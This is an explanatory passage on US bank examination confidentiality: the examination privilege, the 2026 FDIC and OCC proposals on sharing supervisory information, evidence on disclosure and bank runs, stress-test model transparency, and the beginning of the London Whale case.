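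### What happens in a lawsuit

A FOIA exemption doesn't settle whether a litigant can obtain a document through a court. In lawsuits, the agencies rely on the bank examination privilege, which judges created. In *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), shareholders suing a banking group sought documents from its regulators. The appeals court in Washington explained that supervision consists largely of comments by the agency and responses by the bank, and that it depends on both sides being frank.

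The court held that the privilege protects an agency's opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. An examiner's statement that 160 borrowers had defaulted when the model predicted 100 would be fact, while a remark that the bank's managers were too complacent to notice would be opinion. Many sentences in an examination report mix the two, so a judge may have to go through the report line by line.

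A judge can also order an agency to hand over its opinions for good cause. The court listed five considerations:

- how relevant the evidence is
- whether the litigant can get similar evidence elsewhere
- how serious the case is
- what part the government plays in it
- whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future

Suppose shareholders claim that managers hid a bank's bad loans. An examiner's warning may be the best evidence of what the managers knew, which favours disclosure. But if the bank's own emails show the same thing, the agency has a good argument for keeping its report confidential.

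*In re Bankers Trust* (1995) concerned a conflict between a court's power to obtain documents and an agency's claim to own them. Procter & Gamble was suing Bankers Trust over losses on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, here mostly interest rates) and wanted papers the bank had exchanged with the Federal Reserve, whose regulation barred banks from producing them. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Congress had not authorised an agency to order a litigant to disobey a court. But it also held that the privilege belongs to the agency. The Federal Reserve could therefore argue for it, and the trial judge was to read the documents in private before deciding.

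A bank that receives a subpoena for CSI should respond without handing over the papers. Under the OCC's proposal, which largely keeps existing practice, the bank must notify the OCC at once and explain the rules to the court and to the person asking. It may produce the papers if a federal court orders it to after the OCC has had a chance to object. Someone who asks the FDIC for documents in a case to which the FDIC is not a party would first apply to its general counsel, and could seek reconsideration within ten business days and then challenge a refusal in court.

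The bank examination privilege protects the agency's opinions, and the bank cannot waive it, whereas section 1828(x) protects a bank's own legal memos after an examiner has read them.

### Some hard cases

In March, the bank's validators write a memo about the car-loan model's 60 extra defaults, and in June an examiner asks to see it. The bank's copy is still an ordinary business record, so the bank can show it to the vendor or a prospective buyer. If the examiner then asks for a new test, the results are CSI because the bank produced them for the agency. An employee's note summarising the examiner's comments is also CSI, even though no official wrote it.

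Documents that mix the bank's own business with supervisory information are harder to classify. In September, the head of model risk might send the board a paper that discusses the default figures, the plan to correct them and what the regulators are likely to think. The paper serves the bank's business, but parts of it may reflect the examiner's comments. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) doubts that either agency's proposal clarifies the status of internal documents like this one. A careful bank would put the examiner's comments in a separate paper.

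Securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to report certain important facts and forbids them to mislead investors. Bank law forbids a bank to reveal a matter requiring attention (MRA), an official demand that it correct a weakness, even when investors would want to know about it. The bank can instead report the weakness without mentioning the demand. For example, it can disclose that its loss estimates have been too low and that it is spending $50 million to correct them.

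The OCC acknowledges an "inherent tension" between the two bodies of law and has asked whether banks should be able to include some confidential findings in their regular reports to investors. The tension may worsen now that the OCC and the FDIC have restricted MRAs largely to practices that threaten material financial harm. Examiners will write fewer MRAs, but each one would matter more to investors.

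A vendor may ask a bank what an examiner said about the vendor's model. The bank can always share its own test results, but under the present rule a national bank would generally need the OCC's approval before repeating the examiner's opinion. The OCC's proposal would remove the need for approval, but only for a vendor incorporated in the United States that has a contract with the bank, a business need for the information and a confidentiality agreement. The vendor would also have to accept the OCC's power to regulate its work and take enforcement action, as if the bank were doing the work itself.

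If four banks use the same faulty model, each can tell the vendor about its own experience but cannot see the other banks' files. The Comptroller may share confidential information with a bank when he considers it necessary or appropriate, so the OCC could warn all four. An individual examiner does not have that discretion. The OCC might prefer to say that "several institutions" have had trouble with a certain kind of model, though in a small market the banks might guess which institutions it meant.

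Under the OCC's proposal, a bank that receives a senator's letter asking for CSI would still need permission to hand it over. The proposal would let banks give CSI to other federal agencies that demand it, after giving the OCC notice and time to object, but the OCC's definition of an agency does not include Congress. A congressional committee can ask the OCC instead. FOIA states that it does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, though the executive branch has usually read this as applying to committees and not to members acting alone. Section 1906 makes an exception for disclosures that Congress or an authorised committee directs.

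If an analyst at the bank discovers that her managers have been altering the default figures, she can tell the OCC. What she saw for herself is not CSI, and the OCC could demand the figures anyway. Federal law (12 U.S.C. § 1831j) forbids an insured bank to punish an employee for giving a bank agency or the Attorney General information about a possible violation of law or gross mismanagement.

Giving the examination report to a newspaper is much riskier, because the confidentiality rules bind employees as well as the bank, and section 1831j doesn't mention journalists. The risk of taking the report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law, is somewhere in between. The OCC's proposed procedure for sharing with another agency starts with a demand from that agency and notice to the OCC, so it doesn't help someone who wants to send a tip discreetly.

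The general whistleblower law for federal employees protects an examiner who reports what she believes is a cover-up by her own agency. She can take confidential material to the agency's inspector general. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation cannot by itself remove the protection for disclosures to the press. A statute can, however, and an examiner who gave a reporter a list of borrowers could be violating section 1906.

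### What the FDIC and the OCC proposed in 2026

Bankers have complained for years that they need permission for routine conversations. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed relaxing its rule, which would be the rule's first major revision in about thirty years, and the OCC followed with its own proposal in August. Both proposals would let a bank share CSI with certain people without asking first.

| Recipient | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
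|---|---|---|
| Companies in the same group | Allowed, with no confidentiality agreement | Allowed, with no confidentiality agreement |
| Vendors, consultants and outside lawyers | Allowed with an agreement if they are American and accept OCC enforcement; the bank keeps a log | Allowed with an agreement |
| Candidates for senior posts | One at a time for each post, with the board's approval and an agreement | Allowed with an agreement after a job offer |
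| Merger partners | Up to three for a transaction, during good-faith negotiations | Other insured banks, up to three in five years; no cap once the parties have signed a merger agreement |
| Majority shareholders | Under consideration | Allowed with an agreement |
| Trade associations and other non-profits | Allowed for anonymised, combined data or for lobbying by the association | Under consideration |
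| Records at least 25 years old | The OCC would generally release them on request | The bank could generally disclose them itself |

In each case, the FDIC would require sharing to be necessary or appropriate for business purposes, while the OCC would require it to help "the efficacy of the supervision process", which could be a narrower test. Banks and recipients would sign the confidentiality agreements, but both agencies could sue to enforce them.

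The FDIC would also let a vendor that it examines show the findings to banks that already use its services. A bank still choosing a vendor would not see them, although that is probably when they would be most useful. The FDIC has asked whether to extend the rule to prospective customers.

The provision for trade associations might affect public debate the most. Under the OCC's proposal, banks could give CSI to an association for up to three months at a time. The association would remove the names and combine the findings, and could publish the result or use it to lobby. A banking association that claims examiners waste time on trivial paperwork could then count the findings about paperwork instead of relying on anecdotes. A university could collect findings in the same way for research.

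But the numbers might be misleading, since banks would choose whether to take part, and banks with a grievance have the most reason to send in their files. An association would also not have to publish the data behind its lobbying. The FDIC asks how it could stop readers from working out which bank a finding concerns, and whether pooling such information could raise antitrust problems.

The 25-year provisions would help historians more than depositors. Under the OCC's version, the agency would release old records on request unless it found good cause to withhold them, for example because they contained personal information. The FDIC would let the bank itself disclose them, subject to privacy and trade secret law, unless the FDIC told it not to. Researchers would probably prefer the OCC's version, since many banks from 25 years ago no longer exist and the survivors may see no reason to disclose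 their records. Even under that version, the OCC's files from the 2008 financial crisis would not start to qualify for release until 2033. The OCC has also asked whether to publish MRAs or ratings after a set period, perhaps without naming the banks.

The OCC would also remove the warning about section 641 from its rule, and it says it will remove it from its bulletins and examination reports. It thinks the threat of prison has discouraged banks from sharing information lawfully, and notes that the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The FDIC has not made a similar change, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

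The statute would stay the same. The OCC could still refer a case to prosecutors, though it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances, and could take civil action against a bank or an employee. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* adds that trading on leaked findings may violate the antifraud laws. It suggests banks might need to be more careful than before, because more people would have the information.

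### Arguments for and against the changes

Dailey, Taylor and Woodward (2026), lawyers writing for a bank directors' magazine, report officials' arguments for reform. In January 2026 Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve argued that agencies label so much information confidential that banks struggle to coordinate and share risk in ways that would make the system safer. Senator Bill Hagerty urged the agencies to let banks share CSI, under a confidentiality agreement, with outsiders who have a legitimate need for it. He also wanted banks to be able to share it confidentially with members of Congress, which neither proposal would allow without approval.

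The agencies give more practical reasons. The FDIC says it routinely approves many kinds of requests to share the information, so requiring approval wastes time and serves no significant purpose. The OCC argues that a buyer needs to know what examiners have found wrong with a bank, because otherwise it might take on problems it lacks the money or skill to fix. It also admits that buyers want this information so badly that the present rule gives them an incentive to get around it. *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) quotes the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, as saying that public understanding of supervision, and confidence in it, are essential to the financial system. However, most of the proposed recipients are businesses that deal with banks.

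The OCC itself raises some of the strongest objections in its proposal. If buyers could read examination reports, examiners might feel pressure to soften a finding that could spoil a merger. The OCC would therefore make buyers acknowledge that the report was not written for them, give up any claims against the agency and promise not to mention CSI in the contract, so that a sale could not depend on the bank's next rating. These conditions would stop a buyer from suing over a report, but the examiner would still know that a buyer might read it. The OCC also worries that a powerful vendor could refuse to serve a bank unless the bank handed over its examination findings.

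Sharing CSI under the new rule could also waive the bank examination privilege. The OCC says it would not, because the bank, the recipient and the agency have a common interest in good supervision. Some courts have accepted this kind of argument for other privileges. But a bank and a company negotiating to buy it also have opposing interests on price, and judges, not the OCC, decide how far a privilege goes.

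Simpson Thacher expects the condition that vendors accept OCC enforcement to be controversial, and thinks it could make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. State supervisors are concerned about accidental disclosure. A state-chartered bank holds findings from both its state supervisor and the FDIC, sometimes in similar-looking documents. CSBS, the state supervisors' umbrella group, told the FDIC that banks might mistake a state's confidential findings for the FDIC's and disclose them.

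Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October 2026, after *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) extended the FDIC's deadline by five weeks. The Federal Reserve last overhauled its rule in 2020. Bowman had repeatedly suggested reconsidering that rule, but in August 2026 Simpson Thacher described a matching Federal Reserve proposal as only a possibility. The OCC's proposal would not override another regulator's restrictions. A national bank owned by a holding company might therefore be free to show a merger partner the OCC's findings about the bank, but still need the Federal Reserve's permission to share that agency's findings about the parent.

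## Why findings are kept secret, and what happened when some were published

Neither of the 2026 proposals would let the public read an examination report. Courts have justified secrecy as a way to prevent bank runs and keep banks frank with examiners. Defenders of the system usually add that examiners' files contain a lot of other people's confidential information, and that private requests get problems fixed sooner than formal orders do. People tend to offer these four claims together, but they depend on different facts, so any one could be false while the others were true. Congress and the agencies have published some findings since 1989, so we can check parts of the case for secrecy against what happened.

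### Could a published finding start a run?

A bank lends money for years and borrows much of it from depositors who can withdraw it at any time. If too many withdraw at once, the bank has to sell loans and bonds in a hurry, and the losses can make a bank fail that would otherwise have survived. A depositor who hears that others are leaving therefore has a reason to leave too, even if she thinks the bank is sound. So publishing an examiner's doubts could do damage even if they were mistaken. The damage might also spread if depositors elsewhere took one bad report as a sign that their own bank was next.

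Deposit insurance weakens this argument a good deal. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households would lose nothing in a failure. The depositors with a reason to run are mainly companies and wealthy people with larger balances, who are also best placed to use an examiner's opinion.

In *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings*, the financial economists Mehran and Spatt (2024) say the danger of runs is "likely a myth". They point to two leaks that didn't disturb the markets. A press report in October 2023 revealed supervisory information about the condition of regional banks, and in July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the OCC had given 11 of 22 large banks only a 3 for operational risk and governance. But a depositor who learns that half of the large banks have mediocre ratings doesn't know which ones to avoid, so the 2024 leak is weak evidence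 of what would happen if an agency published a named bank's score.

There is better evidence from enforcement orders, which do name the bank.

### Enforcement orders since 1989

The FDIC proposed publishing its enforcement orders in 1985, a year after the collapse of Continental Illinois, one of the largest American bank failures up to then. Banks said publication would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the plan (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*), and the FDIC shelved it.

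Congress nevertheless passed a law in 1989 requiring the agencies to publish cease-and-desist orders signed after 9 August. The timing looked bad, because more than 100 insured banks a year were failing. Banks could still avoid publicity by negotiating a written agreement instead, until Congress extended the requirement to those agreements in November 1990. A published order describes what the bank must fix and how. It also comes close to revealing the bank's rating, because 89% of the FDIC's formal safety orders between 1980 and 1995 went to banks with one of the two worst ratings.

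Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (1999), in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis*, studied 35 publicly traded banking groups whose banks received orders between 1989 and 1994. They estimated how each group's shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far the price departed from that pattern over the three days around the announcement. On this measure, shares fell by an average of about 5%, and the loss grew to more than 8% after a month.

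Shares fell more when investors had known less about a bank's problems before the order. They fell by 8.4% at the four groups that had reported no loss-making quarters in the previous year. They fell by only 1.4% at the nine groups that had reported three such quarters, whose shares had already done far worse than those of other banks in their region over the year.

Contagion was modest. When Bank of Boston became the first bank in New England to announce an order, shares in the region's other banks fell by 2.6%. They fell by 6.1% among the third of those banks with the most commercial property lending, which was the source of much of the trouble, and by 0.2% among the third with the least, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Investors seem to have drawn conclusions about commercial property lending rather than about the region's banks in general.

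But the sample leaves out some of the weakest banks. Jordan and his colleagues dropped four groups whose shares had already fallen below $2 and two whose shares rarely traded, and small banks without traded shares were never included. The deposit figures are also quarterly, so a bank that lost deposits for two weeks and then regained them within the quarter would appear stable.

Other researchers have studied deposits more closely. Gilbert and Vaughan, in *Do depositors care about enforcement actions?*, compared banks under 87 published Federal Reserve orders with similar banks that had none. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2019) followed punished banks from 2000 to 2014. Kleymenova and Tomy made the most useful comparison, between banks that received orders before publication began and banks that received them afterwards.

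| Study | What it measured | Change in deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | The quarter of the announcement, 1989–94 | Total down 1.7%; large fixed-term deposits down 10.3% |
| *Do depositors care about enforcement actions?* | Growth before and after the order, against similar banks | No unusual withdrawals |
| Kleymenova and Tomy | Published orders against unpublished ones | Total 3.2% to 7% lower when the order was public |
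| Delis and colleagues | The year after the order, 2000–2014 | Total down 8.5%; uninsured down 14.5%; insured down 7.4% |

Delis and his colleagues concluded that the largest falls in the table came mostly from the punished banks' own decision to shrink, not from frightened depositors, since a bank that makes fewer loans needs less money. The banks would have shrunk under a secret order too, so the effect of publicity has to be judged by comparing published and unpublished orders. That comparison suggests that publicity by itself reduces a bank's deposits by a few per cent.

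In *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, Kleymenova and Tomy traced the withdrawn deposits mainly to other banks in the same and neighbouring counties. Depositors would be unlikely to move their money to another local bank if they feared for the whole banking system. The researchers also found that deposits returned in the years after the agency lifted the order.

The risk looks more serious for an individual bank that is already failing. *On Deposit Stability in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2017) uses daily balances for every account at one American bank that failed after the 2007–2009 crisis, and finds that uninsured depositors withdrew their money in response to bad regulatory news. Meanwhile, the bank raised its interest rates and attracted large new deposits just under the insurance limit. A bank's total deposits can therefore hold steady while uninsured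 depositors leave.

According to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, a later version of Kleymenova and Tomy's research found that banks under published orders were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks under unpublished ones, and failed nearly nine months sooner. If publication caused all of the difference, this would be the strongest evidence so far for secrecy.

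Two problems weaken this finding. The agencies never released most of the old secret orders, so the researchers found them largely through the notices that lifted them after August 1989. A bank that got an order in 1986 and failed in 1988 would leave no such notice, so the sample probably understates how often banks failed under secret orders. The later version helps by adding some orders from 1983 and 1984 found in the National Archives, but these are only a subset. The crisis was also at its worst in the years just after the law changed, though *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) reports that its results hold up after allowing for the crisis.

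A quicker failure isn't always worse, because an insolvent bank that stays open keeps losing money, and the deposit insurance fund pays for the losses.

These studies support a narrower fear of runs than the one the courts described. Publishing a severe finding drives away some uninsured money and may cause a bank that is already close to failing to fail, but none of the studies found a panic spreading to sound banks. The danger could be greater than this evidence suggests, because the evidence comes from formal orders, most of them against banks already known to be weak, and because uninsured depositors can now move money by phone in minutes. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in one day in March 2023, though its own announcement of losses, not a leaked examiner's report, set off the run.

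The danger was surely larger before federal deposit insurance. Kleymenova and Tomy cite Sriya Anbil's research on the Great Depression, when depositors withdrew money from banks after learning that the banks had taken emergency loans.

### Would banks stop being frank?

An examiner can demand any document in a bank that she knows about, but some of the most useful information isn't written down. For example, a loan officer may have heard over lunch that a borrower is in trouble. The economist Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argued that publication makes this kind of information harder to collect. Investors would like to have what examiners know, and sharing it could spare them from duplicating the work, but examiners may then have less information to share next time.

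Prescott and Slivinski (2009) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* that a bank admitting a problem always has to deal with its supervisor. If the supervisor makes the problem public, the bank also has to deal with the market's reaction. A healthy bank has little to fear from either, so publication mainly hurts the banks whose problems the supervisor most needs to hear about.

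Suppose a bank has lent $50 million to a property developer, and one of its managers learns privately that the developer won't be able to repay it all. If the bank tells its examiner, it must recognise the loss early, hold more capital and answer a lot of questions, which costs it $4 million in total. If it says nothing, there is a 25% chance that the examiner finds out anyway and the bank pays the $4 million plus a $16 million penalty. Saying nothing then has an expected cost of 0.25 × (4 + 16), or $5 million. That is more than the cost of telling the examiner, so the bank tells her.

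Now suppose the agency publishes what its examiners find, and the news costs the bank another $6 million because lenders and large depositors demand higher interest. Reporting the loan would then cost the bank $10 million. Saying nothing would cost 0.25 × (4 + 16 + 6), or $6.5 million on average, so the bank keeps quiet. The examiner, who would certainly have learned of the loan under secrecy, has a three in four chance of missing it, and if she does, the public won't learn of it either.

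The agency can make the bank willing to own up again by raising the penalty or examining the bank more thoroughly. Let *c* be the total cost of owning up, *q* the chance of discovery and *F* the penalty. The bank owns up if *c* is less than *q* × (*c* + *F*), so the penalty must exceed *c* × (1 − *q*) / *q*. With a 25% chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed three times the cost of owning up, or $12 million under secrecy and $30 million with publication. If the agency kept the penalty at $16 million with publication, its examinations would have to raise the chance of discovery to about 39%.

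Mehran and Spatt respond that in Prescott's model, banks have a reason to deceive their supervisors even when findings are secret, so penalties are already needed to deter them. They also object that he counts the drawbacks of publication but not its benefits, such as pressure from investors on a badly run bank. If there are such benefits, they argue, the agencies should publish their findings and punish dishonesty more harshly.

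The example also assumes that investors react the same way to a problem the bank admits and one it hid, which may not be true. If the exposure of a hidden loan cost the bank $20 million in the market instead of $6 million, the expected cost of hiding it would be 0.25 × (4 + 16 + 20), or $10 million, the same as admitting it. If exposure cost any more than that, publication would no longer give the bank a reason to hide the loan. If the developer's default would become public within the year anyway, the bank gains little by postponing the news. The argument may still be right, but it depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

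Prescott also explains why the law forbids banks, as well as their examiners, to reveal ratings. If banks could choose, those rated 1 would announce it. Investors would then assume that any silent bank was a 2 or worse, so the banks rated 2 would disclose their ratings to avoid being grouped with the 3s. This would continue until only the worst banks were silent, and investors could infer their ratings too. Voluntary disclosure would therefore have much the same result as compulsory disclosure. The same could happen on a smaller scale under the 2026 proposals, which would let a bank show its findings to a merger partner, because a buyer might well take a refusal as bad news.

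There is hardly any direct evidence on whether publication makes banks less frank, partly because nobody outside the agencies can read their conversations with banks. The closest evidence comes from Kleymenova and Tomy. Before 1989, a bank with many bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one with few (at the 25th). Afterwards it was 1.75 times as likely. Agencies had come to rely more on public figures, possibly because banks were telling them less in private. Kleymenova and Tomy instead think officials wanted a visible reason for each decision because they knew outsiders would judge it. In their 2019 draft the shift was larger, from 1.27 to 1.81, so the estimate is sensitive to the choice of data.

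It is plausible that secrecy makes banks more frank with supervisors, and a formal model supports this. But claims about how much less banks would reveal without secrecy are still assertions.

### Other people's secrets

An examiner's file on a large loan may contain the borrower's tax returns, its plans to buy a rival and the bank's opinion of the borrower's chief executive. It may also contain the bank's pricing strategy or a vendor's technical documents. Jordan and his colleagues, who favour publication, accept that a bank's future profits could suffer if it had to reveal proprietary information about its customers or strategy. The borrower never agreed to an examination and has a good claim to privacy.

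The need to protect customers' private information doesn't justify as much secrecy as the law imposes, though nobody seriously disputes that need. A CAMELS rating is a single digit that discloses nothing about individual customers. Regulators could report that a bank's managers were slow to notice defaults without naming the borrowers. The enforcement orders published since 1989 describe weaknesses in some detail without disclosing the loan files.

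Congress has separated the two kinds of information in one area of bank examination. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires the agencies to assess how well each bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, including poorer neighbourhoods. The 1989 law made those assessments public from July 1990. Section 2906 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code divides each one into a public part, which has the grade, the reasons for it and the supporting facts, and a confidential part. The confidential part contains references that identify customers, employees or confidential sources, and statements that the agency thinks are too sensitive or speculative to release. Examiners have written thousands of reports in this form.

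Banks receive one of four grades: outstanding, satisfactory, needs to improve or substantial noncompliance. In recent years, well over 90% have received one of the top two. Publication can't have caused this problem by making examiners more lenient, because it began while the grades were still confidential. At Senate hearings in 1988, before grades were published, William Proxmire, the senator behind the Act, complained that nearly every bank got a high one. Publication hasn't fixed the problem either, and readers learn very little from a grade that nearly every bank gets.

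These assessments provide no evidence on whether publishing findings can cause bank runs, since a bank can neglect poor neighbourhoods and still be solvent. They provide only a little on whether publication makes banks less frank with examiners, who work largely from lending data that banks have to report anyway. They are mainly useful as evidence that an agency can publish an examiner's reasoned judgement of a named bank while protecting its customers.

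### Does quiet correction come sooner?

The remaining premise is that confidentiality lets examiners raise problems sooner. An examiner who notices a weak control can mention it in a meeting or write a matter requiring attention (MRA), and the bank can start fixing it that month. A formal order requires lawyers, evidence and usually a negotiation. If every criticism became public, examiners might wait until they were sure of a problem before raising it.

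Some people who want more openness share this worry. Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, proposed publishing the most urgent class of MRA and the "4(m) agreement", both of which are now secret. A banking group signs a 4(m) agreement with the Federal Reserve when it falls below the standards of capital or management that its wider financial businesses require. Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) quotes his reasoning. He thought publicity would be "a powerful nudge" to managers and directors, because shareholders would flee if the bank's response wasn't credible. But he also thought immediate disclosure might make supervisors hesitate, for fear of driving away deposits and customers.

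Mehran and Spatt reply that supervisors already hesitate. Supervisors told them that the fear of being wrong often delays a downgrade by several quarters or longer, even when the bank is plainly in poor condition. At large banks, supervisors may warn managers more than once that a downgrade is coming if they don't act. These delays can use up the early months, when a weakening bank has its best chance of raising capital or finding a buyer. This evidence comes from private conversations and is hard to weigh, but it concerns the process that secrecy is meant to speed up.

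Kleymenova and Tomy's findings are also evidence against the premise. After 1989 the agencies issued more orders, and sooner. The change was larger in counties with more newspapers per resident. Compared with the period of secrecy, the agencies were 40% more likely to issue an order there and acted 31% faster. The banking crisis doesn't obviously explain why newspapers would make a difference. Officials seem to have acted faster when people were likely to read about their orders.

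The orders got worse in some ways. They became 46% longer, with more boilerplate, and a reader needed an estimated five and a half more years of education to understand them. Officials may well choose safer and duller words when they write for critics and lawyers as well as for a bank's board. Examination reports might change in the same way if they were written for publication, and bank directors would then lose the frank document they now get.

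This evidence covers only formal orders. A prompt public order could have replaced a private warning that would have worked, and outsiders can't count the banks that fixed a problem after a private warning. Only the agencies could show how often that happens, by comparing the dates of their private warnings with the dates when banks fixed the problems. Until they do, the claim that private warnings get problems fixed earlier rests largely on supervisors' own accounts.

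According to ABA Banking Journal, Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, wanted regulators to consider making the largest banks disclose material findings, such as examiners' concerns about weak controls. The bank's managers would publish each finding alongside their own explanation. The law review article *Confidentiality in Bank Regulation* went much further, calling for a system modelled on securities law and centred on full disclosure, while keeping strict capital standards and supervision.

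### Stress tests, where publication was the point

In 2009 the agencies tested whether the 19 largest American banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets, had enough capital to get through a deeper recession, and then published projected losses for each bank.

On the day the banks received their results, Keith Hennessey, who had run the National Economic Council under George W. Bush, warned in *Should bank stress test results be public?* that a bank could be healthy enough to survive and still rank near the bottom, and that naming it as one of the weakest might be enough to harm it. The agencies told ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion in total, and no run followed. Three economists at the New York Fed, Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, found in 2010 that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that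 the banks with bigger shortfalls did worse in the market.

As Prescott and Slivinski noted at the time, the agencies wanted this test to restore investors' confidence, and it could do so only if they published the results. The government had also promised to supply any capital a bank couldn't raise privately, so a depositor who read that her bank was short of capital could also read that the Treasury would fill the gap. An ordinary examination report comes with no such promise, so the calm of 2009 is weak evidence that publishing CAMELS ratings would be safe.

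Economists have since asked when publishing such results does harm. Publication can, for example, stop banks from insuring each other. Two banks might know that one of them will lose $10 billion next year, but not which one. If each can survive a loss of $6 billion and they agree in advance to split the loss, each pays $5 billion and both survive. If a published test reveals which bank will lose the money before they agree, the other has no reason to sign, and the losing bank fails. Kleymenova and Tomy attribute this argument to Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, who built on an older idea of Jack Hirshleifer's.

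*Bank Stress Test Disclosures*, by Heitz and Wheeler, lists other drawbacks that Goldstein and Haresh Sapra have identified. Managers may make short-sighted decisions to pass the test. Investors may also rely on the official results instead of doing their own research. That would make share prices less informative, and supervisors use those prices as a warning. Heitz and Wheeler say it is still an open question whether investors do less research. Goldstein and Sapra also saw a benefit in publication, because it disciplines the regulator by letting others judge its work.

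These arguments lead some economists to think the right amount of disclosure depends on the state of the economy. In *Stress tests when is full disclosure too much information*, from the Smith School of Business, Pierre Chaigneau says it is better not to single out weak banks in good times, because depositors who know only that banks are healthy on average will leave their money in place. In a crisis, depositors suspect every bank, and publishing each bank's results can stop them from withdrawing their money from the sound ones. The Federal Reserve's early practice happened to fit this advice. Leitner's *Should regulators reveal information about banks*, from the Philadelphia Fed, notes that the Federal Reserve published less detail about a test it ran two years after the first, when the worst of the crisis was over.

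But if the agencies follow this advice and publish only in bad times, publishing will itself signal that times are bad. Annual publication avoids this problem, and the Federal Reserve has published results for individual banks every year for more than a decade. Banks with poor results have had to hold more capital, but none has suffered a run because of them. However, these tests cover the country's largest banks, which many depositors probably expect the government to rescue.

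### The Federal Reserve's own secrets

In ordinary examinations, the agencies publish most of their methods and keep the results secret. But in stress tests, the Federal Reserve published each bank's results and for years described its models only broadly. From 2019 it released more, including some equations and the losses the models would project on hypothetical loan portfolios, but still not enough for a bank to reproduce its own result.

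The models matter a great deal to banks because their results help set capital requirements. Roughly, if the test projects that a severe recession would cut a bank's capital by 4% of its risk-weighted assets, the bank must hold that much capital above the minimum, plus an allowance for dividends.

The argument for keeping the models secret is that banks could otherwise exploit their gaps. Suppose a model estimates mortgage losses from the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and ignores the borrower's other debts. A bank that knew this could lend to heavily indebted people at higher interest rates without raising its capital requirement. If every large bank did the same, the test would have led them all to be exposed to the same kind of borrower when a recession came.

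*Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion* (Zhao, 2023) models the trade-off in publishing a regulator's models. Publication helps banks by showing them how their assets would perform in different economic conditions, but it also prompts banks whose assets are bad for society to manipulate their reports to get a favourable assessment.

The case for disclosure is about fairness and accuracy. A bank can't challenge an error in a model it can't see, even though the model determines how much capital the bank must legally hold. Bank trade groups sued the Federal Reserve over this in December 2024, and in 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to open up the process. On 30 September 2026 it adopted two final rules, largely as proposed, which the Federal Reserve Board (2026) presented as improving "the transparency and public accountability" of the stress test. Campbell (2026), in *Fed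 finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports a vote of 6 to 1.

One of the rules settles the models for the 2027 test and commits the Federal Reserve to ask for public comment every year on its recession scenarios and on any material change to its models. Under the other, the Federal Reserve will base a bank's capital requirement on the average of its two most recent results, starting in 2028. A bank with a projected capital loss of 3% one year and 5% the next would then face a requirement based on 4% rather than 5%. The Federal Reserve chose 2028 so that the average would include only results from models that the public had been able to comment on. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian report, the Federal Reserve expects the two rules to cut the year-to-year swings in requirements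 by about half without materially changing the total capital that banks hold.

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, said that they would significantly weaken the test and with it the resilience of the banks. He feared that the country would come to depend on a test that lacked credibility and could no longer show whether the largest banks had enough capital. The danger in publishing the models is that banks will adjust their lending to do better on the test, which is different from the bankers' old fear that publicity would make depositors run. One early sign that he was right would be large banks moving into the kinds of lending for which the models project the smallest losses. The Federal Reserve could see that in the banks' own reports, well before a recession showed whether the projections were too low.

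## Whether full access finds the problems in time

The bargain is worth keeping only if examiners with full access find serious problems and get banks to fix them in time. Outsiders usually can't check this because the evidence is confidential. But after very large losses at JPMorgan in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, investigators published much of what supervisors had known beforehand. Economists have also studied whether banks that get more supervision take less risk.

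### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on how likely investors think companies are to repay their debts. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, one of the office's London traders, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. In the first three months of 2012 the face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

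The office measured its risk with value-at-risk, which it defined as the loss it should exceed on only 5% of trading days. In January the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million. JPMorgan raised the limit temporarily, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new model. The office's measured value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although it hadn't cut its positions, and this gave the traders room under the limit to buy more.

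JPMorgan's own investigators later found a mistake in the new model's spreadsheets. To calculate the percentage change in a rate, a spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made the market look half as volatile as it was. For a rise from 100 to 104, it would give 2.0% instead of 3.9%. The bank's model reviewers had noticed that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand and that this invited errors, but they approved the model anyway. In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

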